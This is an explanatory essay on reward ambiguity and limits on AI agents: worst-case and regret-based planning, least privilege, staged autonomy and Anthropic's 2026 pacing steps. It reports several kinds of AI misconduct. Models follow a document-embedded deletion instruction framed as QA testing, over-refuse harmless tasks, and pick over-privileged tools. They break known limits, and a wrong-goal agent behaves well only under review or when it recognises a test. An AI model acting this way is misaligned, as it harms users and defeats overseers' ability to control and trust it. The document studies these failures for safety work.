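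The method assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Let φ be a list of how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows her written reward, and let w be a list of what each terrain is truly worth. The probability that she writes this reward is proportional to

exp(β w · φ),

where β measures how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then makes any w more likely if it would have made her choice a good one.

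Suppose the robot can reach the target in training by a short route across grass, worth 10, or by a longer dirt path, worth 8. Alice could write a reward that produces either route, and she writes one that produces the dirt path. If crossing the grass does harm that reduces the short route's value to 5, then with β = 1 she would choose the dirt path 95% of the time. If grass is harmless, she would choose it 12% of the time. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that grass is harmful by eight. But neither route crosses lava, so her choice is equally probable whatever lava is worth, and the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't change.

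### Planning for the worst plausible reward

In deployment, lava lies across the short route. Suppose the robot considers three values for crossing it equally likely: −20, 0 and 20.

| Choice | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Go around | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

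A robot that maximises its average reward across the plausible reward weights crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as a single reward with the mean weights. Their robot instead samples plausible weights and picks the path whose worst score across the sample is highest, so it goes around the lava.

One version of this rule finds the single set of weights that is worst for the whole path, while another finds the worst weights separately for each step. In tests, the second was substantially more robust, probably because the sample then needs to include only a bad value for each terrain, rather than one set of weights that is bad for all of them at once.

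The rule also needs a reference point. Staying put has a value of 0 under every reward in the table, so it is a safe fallback. In tests, the robot did better when the reference was the average mix of terrain from training, because the new maps usually still allowed a path much like the old ones.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when its inputs included a marker for each terrain. It also avoided lava when it planned from raw sensor readings without a marker. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it then had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched the resulting behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

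This caution can make the robot miss out on reward. If lava surrounds the target, the robot stays where it is, losing 10 points if lava is harmless and 30 if it is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The loss grows with the number of reward functions that fit the data. By Skalse and colleagues' theorem on successor redistribution, an action whose results have changed can have any average reward, so its worst case is infinitely bad. A cautious agent would therefore use only actions that work exactly as they did in training, unless the size of rewards is limited. For example, if the robot knew that it would lose at most 1 point by crossing the lava, the short route would be worth at least 9 points and it would cross.

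A cautious agent would rarely use the support company's new tools. That may be acceptable for a deletion tool, but not for one the company bought because its old tools were inadequate.

### Measuring what the ambiguity could cost

The test of Skalse and colleagues asks only whether an ambiguity can affect the result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure by how much. For every feasible reward r and every possible choice x, they define a loss L(r, x), which is what x would cost if r were the true reward. They then choose the x whose largest loss is smallest:

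minimise over x: the maximum over feasible r of L(r, x).

The loss that remains under this choice, called the data's uninformativeness, measures how badly the data serve the purpose. If it is more than the developer can tolerate, no choice is safe in the worst case, and the developer has to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

One experiment uses a simulated road with a ball, a square and a triangle in its lanes. A learner must estimate how much more a person values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, including a demonstration and several comparisons, leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the learner cannot tell which policy the person prefers. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the error to 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback, as most existing methods do, could give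 an error of up to 1.64.

When the purpose is to plan in a new environment, the loss is regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied this criterion to training levels, and here it is applied to rewards. Minimizing the maximum regret can lead to a different choice than planning for the worst reward. In the lava table, crossing has a regret of at most 18, which occurs when lava is worth −20 and the robot should have gone around. Going around has a regret of up to 22, which occurs when lava is worth 20 and the robot missed it. A robot that minimizes its maximum regret and is limited to the table's three choices would therefore cross.

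Randomising can reduce the worst regret further, but with odd results. At the support desk, always solving the ticket has a regret of 1 if the company meant reward B. An agent that deletes one ticket in three at random has an expected regret of two thirds under either reward, so minimising the worst regret selects that agent. A company that cares about its customers would surely prefer the agent that always solves tickets. Regret counts a missed gain the same as an equally large loss, which makes sense when inaction does serious harm. Planning for the worst reward suits irreversible actions better.

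Like the methods that ask people to choose among goals, both rules need a list of candidates that includes a good approximation of the true reward. They also need an agent that plans with an explicit reward, which a language model does not have. Lazzati and Metelli's main algorithm compares two given policies and does not search for the best one.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Restrictions on a system's actions work even when its goal is unknown. If the company withholds the deletion tool, rewards A and B lead to the same actions as before, so the ambiguity is harmless again. This is an example of least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents, adding that the limits should change with the task and that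 any further access should require explicit authorisation.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that such limits are necessary because training cannot replace them. A model can learn to recognise and refuse harmful text because the text is harmful whoever asked for it. But an action's harm depends on whether it exceeds the authority the user granted, and a command to delete user 7731 looks the same whether or not anyone authorised it. Li and Zhao conclude that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to stay within the authority it was granted, because that authority is absent from the text the model receives.

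They cite three lines of evidence:

- Models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents learned surface patterns. A single word associated with attacks raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. Yet when a document asked for an account deletion "as part of QA testing", a trained model complied 78% of the time, while the original model refused.
- In tasks with many steps, the same training made models fail at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, against 3% for the original model. Refusals led to retries and further refusals, and the share of tasks that ran out of time rose from 13% to as much as 99%.
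- Leading models without this training also used more authority than they needed. The best one chose wrongly in more than a third of requests to select a skill. Broad tools often require fewer details, such as a folder or an account name, which makes them easier to call.

Li and Zhao add that the usual safety score, which counts refusals of bad requests and compliance with good ones, cannot detect the third problem. A model that finishes a harmless task with access to the whole account gets the same score as one that uses a single folder. They want software outside the model to record what the user granted, compare each proposed action with that record, and allow the action, narrow it or ask a person.

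The evidence supports outside checks better than it supports the claim that training cannot work. Developers can often write the granted authority into the prompt, and such a note stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every replay of its attack. Training on ethical advice also greatly reduced Claude's misconduct with tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) proposes training restraint directly by penalising a model only for authority it uses beyond what the task needs. Li and Zhao have a good answer about trust, since an attacker can also write "the user has authorised this" into a document. But the bank experiments suggest a different reason for outside checks, which is that models can know a limit and still break it.

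### Choosing among permitted actions

A permission does not determine which permitted action an agent takes. Suppose the company allows at most 5 deletions per 100 tickets. If it meant reward A and the agent acts on B, the agent uses all five deletions and loses 10 points instead of 200. The cap greatly reduces the loss, but it does not affect whether the five deleted tickets are spam or urgent complaints. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) makes the same point about outside enforcement, which holds whatever the model does but does not change the model's choices. The study looks at whether models choose narrower tools when each tool's description includes a privilege cost.

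More detailed permissions can exclude more bad actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent sees, when it may call them, what it may apply them to, how much data it gets back and what it may delegate. The company could allow deletion only for duplicates. The software can check that the agent marked a ticket as a duplicate, but someone still has to judge whether it was one. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a check before an action can verify budgets, files and tools, but it can only estimate whether the user wanted the action. Users also grant authority in ordinary language, which Zhang and colleagues note is ambiguous. For example, "Clean up the queue" might or might not permit deletion.

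Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. If one agent may mark tickets as duplicates and another deletes every marked ticket, the first can get any ticket deleted without having the deletion tool. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The resources they can use must also be sensitive enough or far enough apart in the organisation. The method then treats the powers of every agent that can be reached by following the arrows as part of the first agent's reach. This gives an upper estimate of what could happen and isn't evidence that it will.

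### Extending powers in stages

A developer can grant an agent a power step by step instead of withholding it indefinitely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes setting a level of autonomy for each skill. The agent moves up only with evidence of competence and a recorded human decision, and it moves down automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, with stricter requirements for evidence and record-keeping at each higher level.

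These requirements mostly test reliability, which is not enough when two goals produce the same behavior at the current level. A million tickets handled well without the deletion tool would fit A and B equally well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) observes that once agents run open-ended work on their own, failures come more often from errors in design or specification than from mistakes in execution. A promotion test based on execution therefore checks for the less common kind of failure at the level where autonomy becomes substantial.

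Human review at an intermediate stage may not reveal the goal either. In the earlier example, if the reviewer approves a share p of attempts to delete, trying is worth 2p under B and −p under A, so an agent acting on A never tries.

| Stage | Value of trying to delete under B | Best action under B | Does it separate A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion tool | – | Solve | No |
| Reviewer approves 30% | 0.6 | Solve | No |
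| Reviewer approves 60% | 1.2 | Delete | Yes |
| No reviewer | 2 | Delete | Yes, but customers lose their tickets |

Under a strict reviewer, an agent with the wrong goal thus builds a spotless record, which the company might take as a reason to drop the review. The test for each stage has to recreate the incentives of the next stage while someone can still undo the results. The company could let deletions go through on real tickets, keep hidden copies and have managers look at what the agent deleted. It would have to repeat the test for every new tool and every reduction in oversight, because each creates new situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. As with the mock tools, this would not expose an agent that recognises the test.

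Automatic demotion also needs a measure that distinguishes between the candidate goals. If the company measures quality by the number of open tickets, an agent that deletes every ticket appears to improve, and the system never demotes it. The company could, for example, ask customers whether anyone solved their problem.

Short steps are safest when conditions change gradually, but a new tool is rarely a small change, even if few other powers come with it. Staging also assumes that developers know when they are extending a system's powers, but Anthropic and its testing partner did not know that their test had an open internet connection.

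### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Developers can also slow the whole expansion. Amodei (2026) announced several such steps at Anthropic, which he leads, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that include alignment. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

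The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Other research continues during the six weeks. If Anthropic kept up the waiting period while AI increasingly automates AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, the estimated delays are about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

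In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since Amodei's concerns the disadvantage to Anthropic and Gould and Bostock's concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive.

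None of these steps was aimed specifically at ambiguity in learned values. The release pause concerns misuse by people, and the waiting period is meant to limit how fast AI can speed up its own development. The training delay comes closest, because better alignment could include more training in situations that distinguish the intended goal from alternative goals. However, Amodei cited only alignment quality in general as the reason for it.

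The 14-day wait has the form of a staged extension, since it withholds one use of a new model for a fixed time. Whether it reduces ambiguity depends on what Anthropic does in those days. Anthropic could test how the model behaves with the tools and permissions it would have in the research, including cases where finishing a task conflicts with respecting its limits. Two weeks is not long for this. After disclosing the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic took almost six weeks to conclude that its models had been misaligned, even with full transcripts of what they had done.
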